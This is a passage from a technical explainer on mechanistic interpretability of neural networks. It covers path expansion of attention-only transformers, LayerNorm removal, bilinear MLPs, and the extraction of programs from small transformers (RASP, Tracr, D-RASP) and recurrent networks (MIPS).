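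The last two rewrites remove an arbitrary choice. Doubling every entry of Q and halving every entry of K changes both matrices but none of the attention scores, which depend only on the product QᵀK. In GPT-2 Small, Q and K together have 98,304 weights per head, while their product has 589,824, so the product is a poor way to run the model. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation describes an experimental alternative that keeps the smaller matrices but uses the singular value decomposition of each product to pick a standard version of them. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their combined matrix is different for each distance between two tokens.

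Like the rules of the tensor compilers, all six hold for any weights, so they don't simplify anything the model has learned.

### Path expansion with one attention layer

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021) used the combined matrices to write an entire small transformer as a sum. They studied models with attention layers but no MLPs, and left out layer normalisation and biases. The derivation for one layer has three steps. Let tₛ be a vector with a 1 for the token at position s and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and let E be the embedding matrix. I leave out the position vectors.

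1. The residual stream starts as xₛ = Etₛ.
2. Each head h adds a weighted average to it. With Mₕ = OₕVₕ and attention weights Aₕ(i, s), position i becomes xᵢ + ΣₕΣₛ Aₕ(i, s)Mₕxₛ.
3. Multiplying by U and expanding the brackets gives

logitsᵢ = (UE)tᵢ + ΣₕΣₛ Aₕ(i, s)(UMₕE)tₛ

Each term follows one path from an input token to the logits. The entries of products such as UE and UMₕE are virtual weights, which connect tokens directly to logits even though no single matrix in the stored model does so.

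The first term depends only on the current token. It can encode, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other terms has two tables of virtual weights. EᵀQₕᵀKₕE determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and UMₕE determines how an attended token changes the logits. Together, the tables describe three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" can be any distance back.

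Splitting these patterns over two tables causes errors that can be traced to the tables. A head that attends from "in" and "at" to "keep", and makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table UMₕE has 2.5 billion entries. Researchers can partly summarise it with eigenvectors, which here are weighted groups of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that the tokens in a group raise their own logits, as they would if the head copied what it attended to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, though Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove it. They compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding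 a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is no longer mysterious but is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### Two layers and more

If we write the first attention layer as 1 + F, where F stands for the summed outputs of its heads, and the second as 1 + G, their composition is

(1 + G)(1 + F) = 1 + F + G + GF

The new term, GF, covers information that a first-layer head moves and a second-layer head then moves again. For heads f and g, it is

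Σₛ (A_g A_f)(i, s)(U M_g M_f E)tₛ

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern and its own matrix. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair brings information from two tokens back.

With 12 heads per layer, two layers give 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths, or 13². In general, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, so each layer multiplies the number of paths by 13. An attention-only model with 12 layers, the size of GPT-2 Small without its MLPs, has

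13¹² = 23,298,085,122,481 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³

paths. Only 144 of them use a single head, 9,504 use two and 380,160 use three, while almost nine trillion use a head in every layer.

Analysts would hope that the short paths matter most, and they can test this without listing every path. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with fixed attention patterns, each time giving the heads only the outputs saved from the previous run. This limits how many heads a path can pass through. In their model, paths through two heads made little difference to the loss. That justifies ignoring those paths for many purposes, but dropping them is pruning, which Huang and colleagues also do after turning each path into a program variable.

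### Which factors still depend on the text

In the expansion, U, E and the matrices Mₕ are fixed after training. The attention weights Aₕ(i, s) vary with the text, and in deeper layers they are complicated functions of it.

A first-layer head computes its scores directly from pairs of tokens, but a second-layer head computes them from residual vectors, each of which is a sum of 13 terms if we count each first-layer head's output as one term. The query and key sides both expand, so each score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. By the twelfth layer, each score has 13¹¹ terms on each side and about 3 × 10²⁴ in total, all of which go through a softmax.

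If we record the attention weights for one text and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. This is like following a single path through the decision tree of a ReLU network, because the formula is exact for the input that produced it. However, we have no simple list of the other inputs it covers, and changing one token usually changes the attention weights.

Some score terms are nevertheless simple enough to explain an algorithm. In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences:

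1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, so that each position also carries information about the token before it.
2. A second-layer head compares the current token with that information. It therefore attends to the position just after an earlier copy of the current token.
3. The head copies the token it finds there, which raises that token's logit.

If a text contains the tokens "D", "urs", "ley" and later another "D", an induction head predicts "urs". The important term in its attention score combines the current token on the query side with the previous-token head's output on the key side. If this explanation is right, induction heads should also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, and in the researchers' test they did.

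The original description was incomplete. The algebra was correct, but a bug in the researchers' program for measuring which terms were large had hidden some connections between heads. A correction added that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Where exact algebra stops

Path expansion needs functions for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Three parts of an ordinary transformer don't have this property.

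*Division in layer normalisation.* The expansion stays exact if each path gets an extra factor for every normalisation it passes through, but these factors depend on the text and on all the other paths. In practice, analysts often record the divisor and treat it as a constant. Suppose the final residual vector is (3, −3), with standard deviation 3, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1). If one head contributed (1, −1) and the divisor is held at 3, the head appears to supply a third of the normalised vector. But without the head, the residual vector would be (2, −2), which LayerNorm also turns into (1, −1), so removing the head does not change the normalised vector.

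Softmax exponentiates each attention score. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), the terms that sum to a score become factors that multiply. Softmax then divides by the total over all positions, so each position's attention weight depends on the terms for every position.

The non-linear function in an MLP can't be applied separately to each term of a sum. For ReLU, ρ(1 − 1) is 0, but ρ(1) + ρ(−1) is 1. The smoother GeLU function in GPT-2 causes the same problem. We can still expand a neuron's input into paths from tokens, and in the last layer we can multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by U to find its direct effect on each logit, but the neuron itself has to remain as it is. This is the most serious gap, because MLPs contain two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. The ReLU symmetries described earlier don't close this gap, since they only reorder or rescale the neurons.

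Current software often approximates the MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces them with transcoders, networks trained to imitate the MLPs using units that are easier to interpret, and then draws a graph of how these units influence each other on one prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a general library, *circuit-tracer*, whose graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. In *causal scrubbing*, a method from the research organisation Redwood Research, an analyst matches parts of the model's computation graph to a simpler graph that people can read, and an algorithm tests the match on a dataset. Unlike TransformerLens' weight rewrites, neither method produces a program proved equivalent to the model.

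### Removing layer normalisation by fine-tuning

Another option is to change the model so that more of the algebra applies. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's variable divisor with a constant, the average standard deviation, in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The first rewrite in the table above can then fold the whole operation into the next layer.

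Replacing every normalisation at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between the residual vectors at different positions.

The table shows the average loss on a filtered collection of texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. The middle column shows a control that had the same amount of further training but no removal.

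| Model | Original | Further training only | LayerNorm removed | Gap to the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | 0.0858 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | 0.0962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | 0.0812 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | 0.0253 |

A gap of 0.0962 means the model typically gives the correct token about 9% less probability. On text like that used in the further training, all four new models had a lower loss than the originals but a higher loss than the controls.

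This procedure changes the function the model computes. The new models perform similarly to the originals on average but behave very differently on some inputs. When the test texts included symbols that didn't occur in the fine-tuning data, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.44 to 130.2. The median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a small number of extremely overconfident predictions caused almost all of the increase in the average.

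The change also removed the mechanism behind GPT-2's "confidence neurons". These neurons barely affect the logits directly, but they lengthen the final residual vector, which increases LayerNorm's divisor and brings all the logits closer together. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three most important ones increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the new model's. The new model was also more confident in general. Anyone who studied the new model instead of the original would get a wrong idea of how GPT-2 regulates its confidence.

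Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect on the logits while holding the divisor fixed, as in the example with (3, −3). As expected, its average error fell from 49% of the size of the true effects in GPT-2 Small to zero in the new model.

The benefit of removing LayerNorm didn't extend to attribution patching. To find out which activations matter, researchers can run a model on one prompt and replace a single activation with its value from another prompt. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the results of many such replacements, treating the rest of the network as linear. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error in these estimates, but Baroni and colleagues found no improvement on 480 prompts after removing it. Their accuracy score changed by −0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The error probably comes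 from the remaining non-linear functions, softmax and GeLU.

### Interference in exact virtual weights

If a transformer has only one layer and no normalisation, we can calculate its virtual weights exactly, at least outside the MLP. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained such a transformer at Anthropic to find out whether people could read those weights.

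The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The table UE has one entry for each pair of current and next tokens, or 16.8 million in total. These entries are computed from about 2.1 million stored numbers, so training can't set each one separately.

Suppose there are three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers, and each token should raise only its own logit. If the three tokens' vectors are evenly spaced around a unit circle, each token raises its own logit by 1 and lowers the other two by ½. No choice of vectors lets every token raise its own logit without changing any others, because the table of each token's effect on each logit would then have rank three, and a residual stream of two numbers limits the rank to two. Turner, Wu and Batson call virtual weights between interpretable parts "interference weights" when those weights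 are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the largest weight in UE is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts the correct continuation, "E", because the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP all give "E" a fairly high score, while each gives its highest score to a different wrong token.

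To expand the rest of the model, the researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 units, called features. The expansion reproduces the original model except for the transcoder's error. It has 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. For these weights, the study measures two properties:

- *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities.
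- *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

The size of a weight was a poor guide to how effective it was or how easy it was to understand. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and easy to understand, but a feature that responds to the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens.

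Reading one path at a time can mislead even when every weight is exact. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights are on inputs that encode position in the text. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels these inputs, so the two together act roughly as a constant.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85%, which leaves about 50 million, increased it by 0.07. Performance was much worse when only 1% were kept, which is roughly the size of the original model. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that about half of all virtual weights are at least slightly helpful. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

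An exact rewriting method would have to keep the harmful weights too, because they are part of the function the model computes. Turner, Wu and Batson think that better features might give a much sparser description, and their results suggest that better filtering of the current features won't be enough. Changing the features can itself be an exact rewrite, but nobody knows how to find better ones.

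### MLPs designed for algebra

Engineers can also choose an MLP whose non-linear part is simple enough to expand. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers have this advantage. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) first developed the idea into a method for reading the weights, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested it on images and language.

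A bilinear MLP applies two matrices, L and R, to the same input, multiplies the results entry by entry and applies a third matrix:

y = P((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Expanding the brackets turns each output into a sum of products of two inputs, so for output k

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ PₖₐLₐᵢRₐⱼ

The numbers Bₖᵢⱼ form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. For one output, or any weighted combination of outputs, it reduces to a square matrix. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, we can replace the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric.

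Take a layer with two inputs and one hidden unit, y = (x₁ + 2x₂)(2x₁ + x₂):

1. *Expand.* The output is 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂².
2. *Write it as a symmetric matrix.* The rows are (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2).
3. *Find the eigenvectors.* They are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5.
4. *Rewrite the output.* Each eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ contributes λ(v·x)², which gives y = 2.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)².

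At x = (2, 1), the original gives 4 × 5 = 20 and the new version gives 20.25 − 0.25 = 20. The two are equal for every input. If we keep only the term with the larger eigenvalue, we get 20.25, which is close but not exact.

The symmetric matrices are also a canonical form. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their matrices are equal for every output, which can be checked with ordinary arithmetic. For ReLU networks, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete.

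Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were large, and the corresponding eigenvectors often looked like parts of the digit, such as the top stroke of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors were similar across training runs. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors showed that the network relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting.

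For a harder test, Pearce and colleagues used a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which a network had to answer "True" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task, and its weights had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the picture. Earlier researchers had solved the original challenge with a combination of methods and knowledge of the dataset. The eigenvector method used only the weights, but it wouldn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

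In language models, individual residual-stream entries don't have obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe each vector as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature responds to phrases such as "not good". Its largest interactions combine a negation with a word's sentiment. Two eigenvectors reproduce much of its behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76 when the feature is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

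Across many features and three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the active feature's strength. Two gave more than 0.75 for most features. The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training the autoencoder 16 times as much raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of autoencoder quality hardly changed.

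The algebra is exact for one MLP but soon becomes unwieldy. Each MLP in the six-layer model takes 512 inputs and has about 3 million weights, but its symmetric tensor has 67 million separate entries. If one such layer feeds into another, each output is a sum of products of four inputs, with up to 2.9 billion coefficients. The language models also still use softmax attention and normalisation, which the bilinear form does not simplify.

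Bilinear models perform only slightly worse. Trained on the same amount of text, a small bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated MLP in many current models. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. SwiGLU also multiplies two results, but it first applies a smooth non-linear function to one of them. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on another 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same extra training with the function left in place. As with LayerNorm, this gives a new model that is easier to rewrite, but exact results about its weights don't carry over to the original.

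## Extracting short programs from small transformers and recurrent networks

Path expansion turns a transformer into a sum with up to trillions of terms, even if its task takes only a few lines to program. To test whether a short program can be recovered from the weights, researchers train small networks on tasks with known good algorithms, such as sorting, copying and addition. They also need a programming language in which operations that are easy for a transformer take little code.

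### RASP and Tracr

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each position of the input. A program starts with two sequences, `tokens`, which contains the input tokens, and `indices`, which contains their positions, numbered from 0. The program builds further sequences with a few operations that mirror the parts of a transformer.

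| Operation | What it does | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| elementwise operation | calculates each entry from other entries at the same position | MLP |
| `select` | tests every pair of positions and marks those that pass | attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | averages, for each position, the values at the marked positions | output of an attention head |
| `selector_width` | counts the marked positions | attention head and MLP |

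Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the first letter of "hey", length − index − 1 is 2, so `select` marks position 2 and `aggregate` returns "y". The expression `selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))` counts how often each letter occurs, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

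*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a computation graph, works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP, assigns these to layers and fills in the matrices. Each variable is stored in directions of the residual stream that no other variable uses. For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. The compiled models have no layer normalisation.

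Several researchers have tried to reverse Tracr's compilation of programs into transformer weights, starting with Baker's master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023). In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated many pairs of programs and compiled weights, and trained a neural network to translate the weights back into code. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original.

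Compiled weights are much easier to read than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models use only hard attention, which ignores all unselected positions, and contain only the components the program needs, though often in more layers than necessary. Most importantly, a short program is certain to exist, because the weights were compiled from one.

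### Transformers trained as programs

Another option is to restrict a transformer so that training can only produce a model that corresponds to a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, store each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Each basic attention head reads one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value. A table lists which key matches each possible query, and the head copies the value from the nearest match.

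Training by small adjustments doesn't work with all-or-nothing choices, so the model starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them. At the end, the software takes the most probable option for each choice and prints the result as Python code. This code is exactly equivalent to the final, discrete model but not to the earlier mixture. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured the difference for one model partway through training on addition. The mixture got 90.5% of the answers entirely correct, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

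Lee and colleagues also used the SMT solver Z3 to find an error in a program that had passed every sampled test. The program counts how often each symbol occurs, but it returned 6 for seven copies of the symbol 4. The cause was easy to find in the code. The program counted to seven correctly, but 7 had never been an answer in the training data, so the final step had no label for it. Lee and colleagues then trained five new models on data with more large counts and ran them on every sequence of one to seven symbols drawn from a set of six. All five were right on all 335,922 inputs, which proves they are correct on that domain.

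The second case was harder to explain. A program meant to list symbols from most to least frequent should turn 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 into 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Its final step adds up scores for each possible answer. For second place, all but one of the terms added up to 15.89 for the symbol 3 and 15.80 for the symbol 4. The last term, a correct count of the 4s multiplied by learned weights, lowered these scores by 8.58 and 1.45, so the program chose 4 again. A reader can follow this arithmetic line by line but can't tell from the code why the weights have these values.

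### Translating an ordinary transformer into D-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and their co-authors work with ordinary transformers of the GPT-2 type, trained in the usual way. Their language, D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"), differs from RASP mainly in that it keeps the softmax of real attention. It starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which represent the token and the position as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The operations are:

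- `select` takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and calculates the score q(i)ᵀA k(s) for each pair of positions i and s.
- `aggregate` adds up several sets of scores, applies softmax and uses the resulting weights to average a variable over the positions so far.
- `element_wise_op` applies any function at each position, such as one of the model's MLPs.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a contribution to the logits.

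In a model with one layer and one head, the residual stream starts as E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. Substituting this into the attention score xᵢᵀQᵀK xₛ and expanding gives four terms, each of which becomes a `select`. For example, EᵀQᵀKE scores pairs of tokens and PᵀQᵀKP scores pairs of positions. The full program has 13 lines: the four `select` lines, two `aggregate` lines that average the tokens and the positions, one line that applies the MLP, five that project the five variables onto the logits, and a last line that applies softmax.

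The program grows exponentially with the model's depth, as path expansion does. But the matrices become easier to read, because they connect tokens and positions directly and their size no longer depends on the width of the residual stream.

Huang and colleagues prove that this translation is exact when each layer normalisation equals (x − mean(x)) · γ′ + β, where a constant γ′ replaces both γ and the divisor. This requires the divisor to be the same for all inputs, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. In practice, they train γ′ to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original model's. The translation is then exact for the modified model but only approximate for the original.

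### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues trained two models to find the most frequent character in a string, one with a single layer and the other with four layers, both with four heads per layer. They report that the translated programs are 56 and 16,201,616 lines long. These figures reflect a step that splits up the MLPs and is not exact in general. The exact translations have 38 and 331,700 lines, according to the formula in the paper's appendix.

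Simplification reduced both to three lines. The first line averages the token vectors, which gives each character's share of the string. The second uses these shares to calculate the logits, and the third applies softmax. In "abac", "a" has a 50% share and "b" and "c" have 25% each, so the answer is "a".

The simplification has several parts:

1. *Pruning.* The trainable gates described earlier remove connections, and a constant replaces whatever each connection carried. Since the full program may be too long to write out, the method first prunes whole groups of lines and expands only what is left.
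2. *Splitting MLPs.* The method tries to replace a function of several variables with a sum of functions of one variable each. This often can't be exact. If f(x) + g(y) were equal to XOR, then f(0) + g(0) + f(1) + g(1) would have to be 0 when paired one way and 2 when paired the other way.
3. *Replacing functions with primitives.* The method tries simple functions from a library in place of the MLPs. One of them, for instance, changes the largest entry of a vector to 1 and all others to 0.
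4. *Replacing matrices with primitives.* The identity matrix becomes `k == q`, which matches equal values, and a shifted identity becomes `k == q-1`. If no library matrix fits, the method looks for one with few non-zero entries, all of them whole numbers.

After pruning, if not earlier, the method no longer guarantees exact equivalence. It repeats the pruning with different penalties to produce programs of different lengths, then accepts the shortest one with at least 90% match accuracy.

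### Copying a string of unique tokens

One task was to copy a list of different numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. The input has a start marker before the list and a separator after it, and the model then has to write the list again, followed by an end marker. The extracted program consists entirely of library primitives:

1. A `select` with `k == q-1` marks the previous position, and an `aggregate` copies the token from there. Each position now has its own token and the one before it. The position of 6, for example, also stores 23.
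2. A second `select` with `k == q` looks for positions where the stored previous token equals the current token. If the model has just written 23, this is the position of 6.
3. A second `aggregate` copies the token from that position, which is 6.
4. A `project` with a scaled identity matrix gives 6 the highest logit.

Two exceptions handle the ends of the list. After the separator, the second `select` has a special entry that leads to the first number. A constant in the last step favours the end marker, so the program outputs it when no number has a high score.

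This is the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found by examining attention heads, but here the software produced it as code without manual analysis. The program shows why the numbers in a list have to be different. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, two positions have 14 as their previous token, so after writing 14 the program would average 23 and 6. When a model was trained on lists in which only the pairs of neighbouring tokens were unique, the resulting program was different and kept track of three tokens at a time.

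Another program uses averages to count. It comes from a model trained on correctly nested brackets, at most four deep, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. At each step, the model had to predict which symbols could come next. The program's first line averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker. Since there is only one start marker, its share represents a count of one. The program allows another "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. After "aaaa", the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, so the program doesn't allow a fifth "a".

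The comparison takes place in an MLP that the method could not replace with a primitive. The researchers worked out the MLP's rule from its outputs for 11 sample inputs, so this part of the explanation depends on human interpretation as well as on the code.

### Which models could be decompiled

The models were trained on inputs of length up to 50, and Huang and colleagues tested them on lengths up to 150. They expected their method to work on models that could handle the longer inputs. This follows from a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of RASP. The conjecture is associated with *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which introduces such a version.

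| | Tasks on which a model generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Tasks on which none did | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as the nested brackets above.

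Whether a model generalises closely but not perfectly matches whether it can be decompiled. The researchers also trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On one task, they could decompile two models although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. On another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. In a separate test, they took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs. Three of the six became decompilable when program and model were compared only up to length 50. For the other three, making the layer normalisation linear still ruined the model.

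Layer normalisation also caused the failures on the five formal languages where the networks generalised well but could not be decompiled. One of these languages consists of all strings of "a" whose length is divisible by four. Another consists of nested brackets at most three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A short program exists for each of these languages, but the network's computation depends on a varying divisor, which D-RASP can't express as a linear step.

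All these models have at most four layers, and each was trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied, but they consider it plausible that language models contain such programs for particular subtasks.

### Changing the basis of a recurrent network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a similar method for recurrent networks, called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it needs in a hidden state h. In the simplest case, both the update and the output are affine:

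h ← Wh + Vx + b
y = Uh + c

The coordinates of h are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix A, we can store Ah instead of h and keep the outputs the same for every input sequence by changing W to AWA⁻¹, V to AV, b to Ab and U to UA⁻¹. Each such change of basis is an exact rewrite, and MIPS tries to choose one that gives a readable result.

Take a network with two hidden numbers and no biases:

h₁ ← h₁ − h₂ + 2x
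h₂ ← h₁ − h₂ + x
y = h₂

Both updates use the old values of h₁ and h₂, which start at 0. For the inputs 3, 5, 4, the hidden states are (6, 3), (13, 8) and (13, 9), so the outputs are 3, 8 and 9. Now let A have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which defines the new variables p = h₁ − h₂ and q = −h₁ + 2h₂. The new value of p is (h₁ − h₂ + 2x) − (h₁ − h₂ + x) = x. The new value of q is −(h₁ − h₂ + 2x) + 2(h₁ − h₂ + x) = h₁ − h₂, which is the old p. The output h₂ equals p + q. The network has become

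p ← x
q ← p
y = p + q

The network stores the last two inputs and adds them. Rewriting changed its matrix W from rows (1, −1) and (1, −1) to rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and every step was exact.

### The five normalisers

MIPS first searches for a small network that solves the task perfectly on test data. It then applies five procedures, which the paper calls normalisers, in a fixed order.

| Normaliser | What it does | Is it exact? |
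|---|---|---|
| Whitening | rescales the hidden space so that the training data spread equally in all directions, which makes the next step more stable | yes, as a change of basis |
| Jordan normal form | chooses a basis in which W splits into small standard blocks | the change of basis is, but learned weights only come close to the intended form |
| Toeplitz | changes the basis again within each block, which leaves W alone and simplifies V | yes |
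| De-biasing | takes the part of b that W would erase at the next step and moves it into c | only if W erases it completely; MIPS also accepts small remainders |
| Quantisation | rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number | no |

The Jordan normal form shows why an exact normal form isn't always what we want. Suppose training didn't quite reach the tidy network above but ended with p ← x + 0.0001q. The matrix W now has two different eigenvalues, 0.01 and −0.01, so its exact Jordan form is diagonal. The corresponding program is

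r ← 0.01r + 50x
s ← −0.01s − 50x
y = 1.01r + 0.99s

This form is exactly equivalent to the slightly imperfect network, but few readers would recognise it as adding the last two numbers. MIPS therefore treats differences below 0.7 as zero when it chooses the blocks. This produces the readable form, with a leftover of 0.0001 that the last normaliser rounds away.

Rounding matters more in a recurrent network than in most others because the network uses the same weights at every step. A hidden value multiplied by 1.01 instead of 1 at each step grows by 22% over 20 steps.

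The effect on the code can be large. Without the normalisers, a program for adding the last five numbers started with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updated them with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, it stored the last five numbers and added them up. (The paper's caption seems to have the two versions the wrong way round.)

### From hidden states to Python

The hidden states are still vectors of real numbers. If the inputs are bits or whole numbers, the states that occur in practice often form tight clusters, and MIPS tries to replace each cluster with a code.

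For an integer code, MIPS looks for a regular grid in the hidden values. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. In several dimensions, it uses a version of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor that works on the volumes of grid cells. For a Boolean code, the number of clusters must be a power of two. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments rises from 24 with four clusters to about 20 trillion with 16.

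Once the states have codes, tables can describe how the network updates its state and produces its output. MIPS then uses symbolic regression to find a short formula for each table. If a linear formula doesn't fit, the search for integer formulas tries all expressions of up to six symbols and accepts one that is right on 100 data points.

In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS turned them into two bits, a and b, and found these rules, where c and d are the next digits of the two numbers:

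a ← b XOR c XOR d
b ← 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

The output is a, and b is the digit to carry, as in addition by hand. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers the Python program but not the network, because converting the network into the program involved clustering and rounding.

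MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark contained only tasks that a recurrent network had learned with 100% test accuracy, so the 30 failures were in extraction, not training. In some, the hidden states were too noisy. A few wrong entries in a table are enough to make the search for a formula fail, even when a person could still see the pattern. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network seems to have used continuous quantities, which no finite set of codes could represent.

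A task counted as solved if the program always gave the right answer, even if the network sometimes didn't. This criterion suits program synthesis, which uses the network only to find an algorithm. For someone who wants to understand a particular network, a program that corrects the network's mistakes is less faithful than one that reproduces them.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to transformers. Its Discrete Transformer builds on Friedman and colleagues' restrictions and stores single numbers instead of vectors. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small MLP usually reads only two numbers. After training, a program checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest recent value. Symbolic regression finds a formula for each MLP.

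For the parity of the last two bits, x and y, the paper reports the formula x + y − 2xy. Multiplying out the extracted code, printed to two decimals, gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.006. Rounding these numbers gives the exact XOR function, so the paper's formula again isn't quite what the network computes.

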